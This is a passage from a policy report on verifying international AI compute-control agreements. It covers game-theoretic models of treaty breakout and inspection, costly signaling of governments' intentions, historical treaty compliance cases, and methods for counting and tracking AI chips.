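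Gan's calculation covers a single period between reviews. Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time remains for punishment. So even if B complies for years early in an agreement, A would learn little about what B will do near the end.

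### When only B knows how tempted it is

In Gan's game, both governments know all the payoffs. The following extension is an illustration and is not Gan's. It keeps the game the same except that A no longer knows how much B values a breakout. B may be restrained (T = 3.2, as before) or tempted (T = 4.5). Game theorists call this hidden characteristic B's type. A is restrained, and B knows this. The response window is 12 months for both.

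| Type of B | Value of a breakout | Detection needed | Findings needed per month | Cost to each side | Gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 3.2 | 32% | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Tempted | 4.5 | 57% | 0.071 | 1.91 | 1.5 |

Deterring the tempted type requires a detection probability of (4.5 − 2.5)/(4.5 − 1), or 57%. Inspections that strong would lower each side's payoff by 1.91, which is more than either gains from the agreement. A can therefore only offer weaker inspections and hope that B is the restrained type.

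A cannot use B's answer to the offer to tell whether B is restrained or tempted. Suppose A proposes inspections that have a 36% chance of detecting cheating in time and reduce each side's payoff by 1.01. A restrained B accepts and complies, for a payoff of 2.5 − 1.01 = 1.49. A tempted B accepts and cheats, for an expected payoff of 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 4.5 − 1.01, or about 2.2. Either type would get only 1 by refusing, so both accept.

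A also cannot drive the tempted type away by proposing more expensive inspections. A tempted B gains more from the agreement, so it will accept any inspection cost that a restrained B will accept. If the cost rose slightly above 1.5, the restrained B would refuse, while the tempted B would still gain as long as A kept complying. To tell them apart, A would need B to do something that burdens a tempted government more than a restrained one.

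Should A sign without knowing? Let q be the chance that B is tempted. If B is restrained, A gets 2.5. If B is tempted it cheats, and A gets 1 if it finds out in time and 0.6 if it does not, which averages 0.6 + 0.4p. A prefers signing to an immediate race if

(1 − q) × 2.5 + q(0.6 + 0.4p) − 27m ≥ 1.

At the minimum rate of 0.032 findings a month, this holds until q reaches 36%.

But A must also be willing to comply once it has signed. At the minimum rate, A is only just willing to comply if B is certain to comply too. The slightest doubt about B makes waiting less attractive to A than racing, so A cheats, even though its own ambitions have not changed.

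To keep A honest, B's inspections of A have to be stronger than the minimum. By cheating, A would expect 3.2 − 2.2p against a restrained B, which would catch it with probability p, and 1 against a tempted B that was already advancing. A pays for the inspections in either case, so their cost drops out, and A complies if

(1 − q) × 2.5 + q(0.6 + 0.4p) ≥ (1 − q)(3.2 − 2.2p) + q.

More frequent inspections make this condition easier to meet but make signing less attractive. The largest q that satisfies both conditions is just under 28%, at about 0.0375 findings a month (p = 36%).

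At the limit of q = 27.7%, A expects 0.723 × 2.5 + 0.277 × 0.745 = 2.01 from complying and 0.723 × 2.40 + 0.277 × 1 = 2.01 from cheating, so it is indifferent. Subtracting 1.01 for the inspections leaves 1.00, the same as A would get from racing at once. If q is any higher, no rate of inspection works, because A cheats when inspections are weaker and refuses to sign when they are stronger.

Below the limit, the agreement survives, but A takes a considerable risk. If B is tempted, it cheats every time and succeeds in 64% of cases. Near the limit, A therefore signs knowing there is about an 18% chance that B will break out without a response from A. Neither B's signature nor a year without incident would be good evidence that B was complying.

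The 28% limit depends on the invented payoffs, especially the 0.6 that A gets if it waits while B pulls ahead, which is only slightly worse than a race. If A valued falling behind at −1, the limit would fall to about 13%. How bad falling behind would really be depends on what B would do with its lead, which is something else that only B knows. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the hidden characteristic is whether a state would use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty.

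B might also be hiding a belief rather than an ambition. Suppose B privately thinks that the chance of catastrophe is 10% whatever anyone does. Gan's formulas then give C = 2.5, T = 3.7 and R = 1.9, so A would need a 67% chance of detection to deter B. But B gains only 0.6 from the agreement, because it thinks racing is expensive without making catastrophe more likely. The inspections it would pay for give only a 23% chance of detection. Such a government doesn't believe the warnings that led A to propose the agreement, but it need not be aggressive.

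### Can monitoring replace trust?

Coe and Vaynman (2019) claim in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that with enough monitoring there is "no need for trust" and it does not matter whether either side wants to overturn the existing order. If they are right, A can stop worrying about B's type.

They compare an agreement under perfect monitoring with no agreement at all. If B starts to arm, A learns of it immediately and responds just as it would have without an agreement. Cheating therefore gains B nothing over having no agreement, while complying saves both sides the expense of arming. This is true even if B could arm very quickly and A could respond only slowly. Because B strictly prefers the agreement, monitoring can be somewhat less than perfect and still deter cheating. They assume that inspectors do not also learn military secrets, a risk that Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle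 to arms control in practice.

In the example with two types, if inspections cost 21m instead of 27m, 57% detection would cost each side slightly less than the 1.5 that it gains. Both types of B would then comply, and A would not need to know which one it faced. In principle, enough detection could deter any temptation, because the required rate, (T − C)/(T − R), stays below 1 as long as C is greater than R. A government that valued a breakout at 10 would need 83% detection, and one that valued it at 100 would need 98.5%.

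A still has to know how much monitoring is enough. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the required level rises with B's temptation, which both sides know, and B can hide only whether it is arming. If B's temptation is also hidden, A has to design inspections for the most tempted government it thinks B might be. A restrained B would then have to accept far more intrusive inspections than its own intentions call for, and might take the demand as a sign of hostility.

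If monitoring costs enough, that could also prevent an agreement, though Coe and Vaynman suspect that this is rare. They leave the running costs of monitoring out of their model because these are usually tiny compared with the costs of arming or war. In the example with two types, cost is the only reason A cannot deter a tempted B. But Gan chose the figure of 27 for illustration, and nobody knows what monitoring would cost relative to the value of a pause. If it is as cheap as Coe and Vaynman think arms inspections usually are, governments could afford to plan for a very tempted B, and the 28% limit would not apply.

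False alarms would also make compliance less attractive. Coe and Vaynman's model and Gan's game both allow for missed violations but not for false alarms. If an honest B ran a 10% risk of a false accusation that restarted the race, compliance would be worth 2.35 to B instead of 2.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter even a restrained B would rise from 32% to 39%. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions much, but that an agreement becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises. False alarms may matter more for compute than for missiles, because permitted and forbidden work run on the same chips.

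Finally, monitoring deters B only if B prefers the agreement to the open race that would follow detection. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the government that values winning at 3 prefers the race. With an even chance of winning, it expects 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35 from an open race and 1 from the agreement, so it can leave the agreement and has no need to cheat in secret.

Coe and Vaynman argue that because arming wastes resources, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer, and A can offer B better terms. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that a country that is behind could make concessions to bring the leader in. But once A is willing to make concessions, hidden intentions matter again. A restrained B, which would have signed the original agreement, can now gain by pretending that it needs persuading. Fearon described this incentive to misrepresent resolve. A can use good monitoring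 to detect cheating, but not to learn how little B would have accepted.

Monitoring can therefore replace trust in B's promise not to cheat if inspections would deter B even if its temptation to cheat were as strong as it could plausibly be, both sides can bear the burden of inspections, and B would be worse off in a race. If any of these conditions fails, A needs independent evidence of what B wants.

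### Hidden capability

A government can also hide its capabilities, though inspectors can uncover some of them by counting chips. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show that the two sides do not always behave more safely when each knows how strong the other is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state decides how much to spend on safety, which slows it down. The more capable and less careful state is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. They compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public.

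If states learn from public information that their capabilities are far apart, they compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of catching up and the stronger one has room to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. Public information is safer overall than private information when luck plays a large part in who wins, but it can be more dangerous when even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

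Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that rush. Information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik revealed that the competition was close. The United States, which had not been treating its own satellite as urgent, sped up and launched one four months later. These cases fit the model but do not test it, since governments had many other reasons for what they did.

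The model's dangerous case closely resembles the one a compute-control agreement has to deal with. A breakout is tempting because a lead might be decisive. If two governments learned from a chip count that they were nearly equal, each might conclude that a small secret advance would be enough to gain such a lead. The model does not settle how they would behave under an agreement, because its states cannot agree to pause and nobody inspects them. The model's states also know how much the other would mind losing, whereas a real chip count would leave each government as uncertain about the other's resolve as before.

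## Can a government prove that it means to comply?

An action is good evidence of honest intentions only if a government that planned to cheat would be unwilling to copy it.

### When an action reveals intentions

Suppose government B gains 5 from being trusted, whether it is restrained or secretly tempted to break out. If a restrained B would lose 2 by taking an action and a tempted B would lose 8, only a restrained B will take it, and government A learns B's type by watching. Game theorists call this separating, because the two types behave differently. If both types would lose only 2, both would take the action and A would learn nothing, which is called pooling.

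*Costly signaling in autocracy* (2021), which models rulers who stage shows of force to discourage revolution, states the general rule that a signal conveys information only if sending it is less burdensome for the type of sender that wants to stand out. A government therefore can't prove that it means to comply by making a large sacrifice if a dishonest government would make the same sacrifice just as readily.

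Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for example by making a public commitment that voters will hold them to. Or they can sink costs by paying now for something like mobilising troops, whatever happens afterwards. In his models leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon concedes that leaders do sometimes bluff in real crises. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, shows one way this can happen, using a model in which leaders can gain by bluffing because mobilisation both costs money and improves a state's chances in a war.

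Fearon's signals work well for threats because the resolute state has more to gain. If a territory is worth 10 to a resolute state and 4 to an irresolute one, only the resolute state will give up 5 to show that it would fight for it. With a promise not to cheat, the government most eager for a breakout gains the most from being trusted, so it will give up more for trust than an honest government will. In the private-type example, a tempted B therefore accepts any inspection burden that a restrained B accepts.

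Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory, fall due later whatever the government does. The government pays reducible costs at once but recovers them if it keeps its word. Quek's example is a state that backs up a threat of war by building bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it fights but waste its money if it backs down.

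In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely an unnamed country was to carry out a threat of war. Participants read that the signal had cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. All four kinds of signal made the threat more believable at a cost of 10, but only reducible costs did so at a cost of 2. The experiment measured what ordinary people find convincing, not whether a dishonest government would send the same signal, which matters more for a treaty.

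### Would an aggressive state make the same promise?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest apply all four kinds of signal to the question of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive AI lead to threaten their survival. This promise differs from a promise to keep a compute limit, but the difficulty is similar, because a state with bad intentions also wants its rivals to believe its promises.

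Their games have two players, states A and B. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal of size m, and then B decides whether to attack before A obtains its lead. If B waits, A gets the lead and chooses whether to exploit it. An attack reduces each side's payoff by c. Exploiting the lead gains A V if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. B would rather fight than be exploited.

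The table gives an aggressive A's payoffs after it has sent the signal. (For a restrained A, V is zero.)

| Signal | B attacks | A exploits its lead | A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | −c − m | V − m | −m |
| Installment costs | −c | V − m | −m |
| Tied hands | −c | V − m | 0 |
| Reducible costs | −c − m | V − m | 0 |

With sunk or installment costs, A pays m whether it exploits its lead or holds back. An aggressive A still gains V by exploiting its lead, so it always does. Suppose that an attack would cost A 3 (c) and that dominance is worth 5 (V). If A is restrained, it would pay up to 3 to avoid an attack. If A is aggressive, it would pay up to 8, because it avoids the attack and also gains dominance. An aggressive A would therefore copy any signal that a restrained A was willing to send.

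With tied hands or reducible costs, A avoids the cost by keeping its promise. If m is 4, an aggressive A gains 1 by making the promise and then breaking it. If m is 6, it would lose 1 by breaking the promise, so it keeps it. Aggressive and restrained governments still make the same promise, so B cannot tell them apart, but B is safe with either. This works whenever m is at least V.

Patell and Guest find one case in which tied hands or reducible costs would reveal that a state is aggressive. Suppose an aggressive A would lose r by leaving its lead unused, perhaps because it fears that B would catch up. If r is at least c, and m is at least V + c, A would rather fight immediately than make the promise. With r = 4 and m = 9, for example, making the promise leaves A with −4 whether it keeps or breaks it, while war leaves it with −3. B then learns that A is aggressive, but only through the war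 that the signal was supposed to prevent.

Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which their games leave out. These are steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for A to exploit its lead, such as building AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or that reliably refuse to. An aggressive A might accept a real guarantee to avoid an attack, and would then be harmless, but it would much prefer to fake one. B would need to check that the systems it knows about have the promised limits and that A has no others in secret. Even a system with the promised limits might help A invent other dangerous technologies or build a successor without those limits.

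### Power and intentions can change

A signal that is convincing today may not be convincing later. One reason is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty has to outweigh A's temptation once A has its lead, and by then the penalty may look small. If AI makes A's economy grow very quickly, a sum that is enormous today could become trivial. A's reputation may also restrain it less. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if their own country benefits, and countries that A can dominate have few ways to punish it.

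The type shift problem is that A's intentions may change. Standard signalling models treat a state's type as fixed, but governments get new leaders, and leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Let p be the chance that a restrained A becomes aggressive before it obtains its lead, and let L be B's loss if A then exploits it. B refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c/L.

If B would lose 3 from war and 30 from domination, it can tolerate at most a 10% chance of domination. The formula assumes that B relies on A's good intentions. If A's penalty for breaking its promise already exceeded anything new leaders could gain by breaking it, they would keep the promise too.

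A compute-control agreement might have to survive several changes of government, so evidence about intentions has to be renewed. In the private-type example, A can sign only if the chance that B is tempted is below about 28%. Suppose A is certain at signing that B is restrained, but each year there is a 5% chance that B becomes tempted and stays that way. If A learns nothing more, the chance that B is tempted passes 28% after a little over six years. That is just long enough for the five-year pause in Plan A, but the halt in the MIRI draft could last for decades.

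### What carries over to compute limits

The result about sunk and installment costs also applies to compute-control agreements. A government planning a breakout will match any expense that does not depend on its later behavior.

In other respects, the games are too pessimistic for compute limits. In them, A is certain to obtain a decisive lead, and B can prevent this only by attacking first. Under a compute limit, neither side has such a lead yet. B can inspect A and restart its own development if it discovers a breakout in time. The penalty for cheating does not have to outweigh the full value of a breakout, because the risk of being caught already deters A somewhat. Shifts in power are also less of a problem while both sides keep the limits, since neither becomes strong enough to ignore penalties. A successful breakout would bring the problem back, so any penalty has to take effect within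 the response window.

The games are too optimistic about restrained states, because a restrained A has nothing to gain from exploiting its lead. In Gan's example, even a restrained government would cheat if nobody were watching, so a government could prove that it has no wish to dominate anyone and still need inspections to keep it from cheating. Also, only A has secrets in the games, whereas both parties to a compute agreement would have to prove their intentions.

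### Four things a government could do

A government could open its data centres to inspectors before an agreement requires it to. Both types of B would give up some commercial and military secrets. A tempted B might lose more, because it could no longer use those sites for a breakout, and this extra loss makes the action informative. If B planned to cheat with hidden chips instead, it would lose no more than an honest B and could open its declared sites just as readily.

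Such a signal can still be useful. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is tempted, which is too high for an agreement in the private-type example. Suppose also that a restrained B would certainly open its data centres, but a tempted B would do so only half the time, because half of such governments would need those sites for a breakout. If B opens them, the chance that it is tempted falls to

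(0.4 × 0.5)/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 25%,

which is below the 28% limit. However, the tempted governments that pass this test are the ones with somewhere else to cheat. Inspectors would be less likely to catch them than the average cheater, so the true limit would be lower than 28%.

A government could also place assets in escrow with a third party that returns them only if the government keeps its promise. This is a reducible cost. Patell and Guest point out that a government could wait until it had recovered its assets and then cheat. They suggest using AI chips as the assets, because a country could keep them abroad indefinitely and still use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if their owner broke its promise. A powerful owner might take them back by force, though it would then have to act against its rival and the host country at the same time.

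In the private-type example, with a 36% chance of timely detection, a tempted B expects about 3.2 from cheating and 2.5 from complying. If B forfeits its pledge only when A catches it in time, the pledge has to be worth about 2 to deter it, which is twice the value that Gan's governments place on survival. Inspections that raised the chance of detection to 42% would reduce the required pledge to about 1.3, but they would use up 1.2 of the 1.5 that each side gains from the agreement. False alarms make large pledges risky for honest governments. If B ran a 10% risk of losing a pledge of 2 through a mistaken accusation, it would lose 0.2 on average even if it never cheated.

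A pledge of the right size would not usually reveal B's type. A tempted B would still prefer complying to an open race, so it would sign and comply, just as a restrained B would. The exception is a government like the one in Aarne and Petrie's model that values winning at 3 and prefers a race to any agreement. It would sign only to cheat, so it would have no reason to sign once the pledge removed the gain from cheating, and its refusal would be evidence of its type.

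Chips have an advantage over money as a pledge, because a host that seized them would also take away some of the government's means for a breakout. Seizing them would not help against chips the government had hidden at home.

Domestic law constrains a government if breaking the law would harm it. Patell and Guest suggest that the US Congress could tighten its control over military action and secret weapons programmes. Similar laws for a compute limit could make unlicensed training a crime, protect whistleblowers and require the legislature to approve any withdrawal. A government tempted to cheat would pass the same laws if it expected to be able to repeal them or secretly exempt itself. American law on covert action shows how such exemptions might work. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but can limit or delay the notification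 in some cases, and Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely. Congress has not enacted any of the three war-powers reform bills they cite, from 2014, 2021 and 2023.

Such laws constrain a government more where courts and legislatures are independent. A government that controls its courts could pass the same law with little risk, so the law would be weaker evidence that it means to comply. A government that does mean to comply might also refuse to bind itself. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democratic leaders may avoid legally binding environmental agreements because they expect voters to punish them if they fail to comply. If a democracy preferred a non-binding compute agreement, its leaders might be planning to cheat, or they might intend to comply but fear being punished if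 they fail.

Continuous monitoring is an installment cost, meaning one spread over time, so a government's willingness to accept it reveals little about whether it means to comply. Monitoring is valuable because it produces evidence and because the government has to keep consenting to it. If new leaders reject the agreement and expel the inspectors, the other side gets an immediate warning. But leaders who decide to cheat in secret will let the inspectors stay, so continued cooperation reveals less about a government's intentions than ending it does.

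All four actions are meant to show that a government will not cheat. A government may also want to show that it would respond if the other side cheated. That is a threat, so sunk costs can work as they do in Fearon's model. A could keep unused chips and trained staff ready to restart development. Like Quek's bomb shelters, this reserve would make A's threat easier to carry out and therefore more believable. But A could also use the reserve for its own breakout, so keeping it would make A's promise not to cheat less believable.

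### What a signature reveals

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Signing therefore exposed the Soviet Union to almost no risk, and a government that intended to cheat could sign as easily as an honest one.

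Soviet leaders then expanded their biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the work inside pharmaceutical and vaccine research. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned far more in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued after the Biological Weapons Convention.

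American actions had not reassured the Soviet Union either. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stockpile, a bigger sacrifice than signing a treaty. Former Soviet scientists later recalled assuming that the renunciation was a lie. Destroying a known stockpile could not prove that no secret laboratory existed. Some people in the Soviet programme may therefore have believed that they were keeping up with a rival that was also cheating. An outsider cannot tell whether a government is cheating out of fear or ambition.

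The delay is the most worrying part of this history for a compute agreement. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the treaty was signed, whereas the response window in the private-type example is 12 months. Large data centres are easier to see than laboratories that also make vaccines, so a secret AI project might not stay hidden for as long. But the anthrax outbreak shows that even dramatic evidence may not rule out an innocent explanation.

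One case cannot show how often governments that sign a treaty mean to comply, so political scientists have studied a financial treaty with many more members. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that countries that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not.

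von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, questioned whether the treaty had caused this difference. A treaty constrains if it makes countries behave differently from how they would have behaved without it. It screens if countries that were going to comply anyway are the ones that join. Using records of up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, von Stein found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign after they had already removed most of their restrictions.

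To separate the two effects, von Stein built a statistical model of which countries sign and how signatories and non-signatories behave. The model allows for unmeasured influences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, that affect both the decision to sign and later behaviour. After accounting for these influences, von Stein found that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restore restrictions in the first year after lifting them, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concludes that Article VIII mainly screened out governments that were unlikely to comply, because joining took political effort they would not make.

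In a reply in the same issue of the journal, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign sincerely and later face an unforeseen temptation to cheat. The consequences of breaking a formal promise may then help it resist. In a compute agreement, this would strengthen a government's resolve to keep the limits.

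They also dispute von Stein's statistics. One variable in her model predicts almost perfectly whether a country has already signed, which makes the estimates unreliable. Most of the gap between the two results came from other choices, especially how each model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. If Simmons had handled time as von Stein did, the two estimates for countries that had restricted payments the year before would have differed by less than one percentage point.

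Simmons and Hopkins then looked for non-signatories similar to 66 countries that had signed, comparing their earlier restrictions, economic conditions and signs of political will such as openness to foreign capital. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the signatories. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

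This method can match countries only on characteristics that researchers can measure, so it assumes that no hidden difference affects both signing and compliance. Private resolve would be such a difference. Von Stein's model is meant to allow for hidden differences, but it depends on fragile assumptions. The dispute therefore leaves open how much of the compliance the treaty itself caused. Both sides agree that governments that sign differ from those that don't, so a signature gives some information about a government when joining takes real effort.

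Article VIII is a poor guide to a secret breakout for two reasons. The IMF could see whether a country restricted payments, so the studies measure open violations. And a country gained little by signing in bad faith, whereas a government planning a breakout would gain time while its rival held back. A compute agreement could copy the IMF's approach by requiring governments to register their chips and move them to declared sites before receiving any benefits. This would screen out governments that were unwilling or unable to make the effort, but not one that registered most of its chips and hid the rest.

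A good record of compliance can also mislead if the treaty requires little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare governments to school orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsal time. The orchestras may make as few mistakes as before because they have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments may comply with most treaties because they choose ones that require little change. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it.

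A model of tariffs shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut them, each is tempted to raise its own tariffs again while the other keeps its tariffs low. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each country would punish a violation for two periods. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

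The arms treaties that Downs and colleagues examine mostly fit this pattern. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly the number the two countries had built or were building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) went further and cut the warheads it covered by about 40%, but the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to know what would have happened without the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and Japan violated it systematically and often secretly. For example, the cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it did notice.

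These examples make it risky to predict compliance with a halt to AI development from the good record of treaties in general. They do not prove that deep treaties fail, and Downs and colleagues accept that some have survived with little enforcement. The same caution applies within a single compute agreement. If two governments began by only declaring their large training runs, as Daley proposes, years of accurate declarations would show that they were willing to share information. A ban on those runs would tempt them far more to cheat, so their record would be weak evidence of whether they would obey it.

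## How can AI chips be counted and hidden ones found?

If a government registers most of its chips and hides the rest, inspectors have to notice that some are missing. They can track new chips from the factory so that none disappear, and they can search for chips that are already missing. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they concentrate on a third task, checking what registered chips are doing. That check does little good if a government can run a forbidden project on chips that inspectors don't know about.

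### From the factory to the scrapheap

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few factories make them. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins processors to high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors can check its figures against those of the memory makers. If a packaging plant reported 100,000 finished chips but had received enough memory for 120,000, it would have to account for the difference, perhaps by showing inspectors the chips that failed testing.

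Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track all new AI chips today, because a factory for advanced chips would be too large and complex to build in secret, and governments could halt production at any plant they were unable to monitor. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's counts. American inspectors would need access to plants in China to count Huawei's chips.

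Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that use them, while others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider it infeasible to follow every chip along these routes. They suggest tracing a random sample and comparing export licences, invoices, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts.

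A registry would combine these records into one list of every chip's serial number, owner and location. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, would have to create one. Its existing records show how many chips a customer has received, but not how many it still has. Only data centres with a special import authorisation must keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. Under a compute-control agreement, every owner would have to update the registry after installing, moving or selling a chip.

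Owners would also have to report chips that fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a country with a million chips would scrap 4,500 a year. If inspectors accepted these reports without seeing the chips, a government could report working chips as failed and collect thousands of them for a hidden cluster. Inspectors would need to receive the failed chips or watch them being destroyed.

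### How accurate does the count need to be?

Inspectors can work out how many chips a country should have and compare the result with what they find:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − chips destroyed.

Suppose country B starts with 900,000 chips, makes or imports 150,000, and exports or destroys 50,000. It should have a million. If inspectors find 990,000, then 10,000 chips, or 1%, are missing.

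How much this matters depends on the compute threshold. If each missing chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a fifth of an H100's theoretical peak, the 10,000 chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸. At that rate, they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. The table gives the number of hidden chips needed to reach each threshold within a year.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Hidden chips needed | Share of a million chips |
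|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 0.008% |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | 0.08% |
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 0.8% |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 7.9% |

A chip count accurate to within 1% would be good enough for a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, not quite good enough for 10²⁶, and nearly useless for the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴. The MIRI draft also assumes that chips run at half their peak speed, which would cut the number of hidden chips needed by another 60%. If governments lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, the count must also become more accurate.

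A gap in the count does not reveal why chips are missing. B may have hidden them for a breakout, a company may have smuggled them abroad, or a clerk may have entered the wrong number. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is tempted to cheat, that a tempted B would certainly leave a gap this large, and that an honest B would do so 30% of the time through poor records. When A finds the gap, its estimate rises to

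0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45%,

well above the 28% at which the agreement in the earlier private-type example fails. If honest governments left such gaps 90% of the time, the estimate would rise only to 22%, and a cheater could hide among the bookkeeping errors. Good records therefore protect an honest government from suspicion as well as making cheating easier to notice.

The calculation also relies on the opening stock, the chips that companies bought before anyone was tracking them. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips, or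 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If they missed the other 1.5% of 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would remain hidden. In the unlikely case that one government had them all in a single cluster, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten days.

### Checking that registered chips are where they should be

Inspectors can check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If 1% of registered chips are missing, a random sample of n chips has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of including at least one missing chip, which is 95% for a sample of 300. But if only 79 chips in a million are missing, inspectors would have to check about 37,000 for the same chance. Sampling also cannot detect chips that were never registered.

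Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways to check on exported chips and their buyers. They think governments could introduce all of these checks within about a year.

| Method | What it observes | Maturity | Effectiveness | How it can err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Licences, invoices, shipping records | Relatively established | Low | Forged papers, unrecorded resale |
| Customer checks | Who owns and controls the buyer | Established | Medium | Front companies, incomplete data |
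| On-site inspection | Chips and serial numbers | Established | High | Replicas, false labels |
| Remote video | Server rooms, through cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Random return requests | Whether a chosen chip arrives on time | Novel | High | Replicas, swapped serial numbers |
| Signal delay | How quickly a chip answers a server | Novel | High | Manipulated delays, chips that are offline |

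The ratings are the researchers' judgements and are not based on tests. "High" means that even a well-resourced buyer with links to a state would find the method hard to evade. However, these methods are meant for a government checking on foreign companies. In a compute-control agreement, the suspected cheater may instead be a government that runs the customs service and can order companies to falsify records. Documents from that country would then be weaker evidence than records from foreign suppliers.

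On-site inspectors can be fooled as well. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied serial numbers replaced servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm who their hosts are, check labels for tampering, and test that the equipment works. A stronger test uses a secret cryptographic key inside each advanced chip. Inspectors send the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to compute a response that a replica could not produce.

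Cameras are cheaper than visits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses them in tamper-indicating cases to watch nuclear material. The main new danger is fake video that AI generates in real time. An auditor can make such video harder to fake by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

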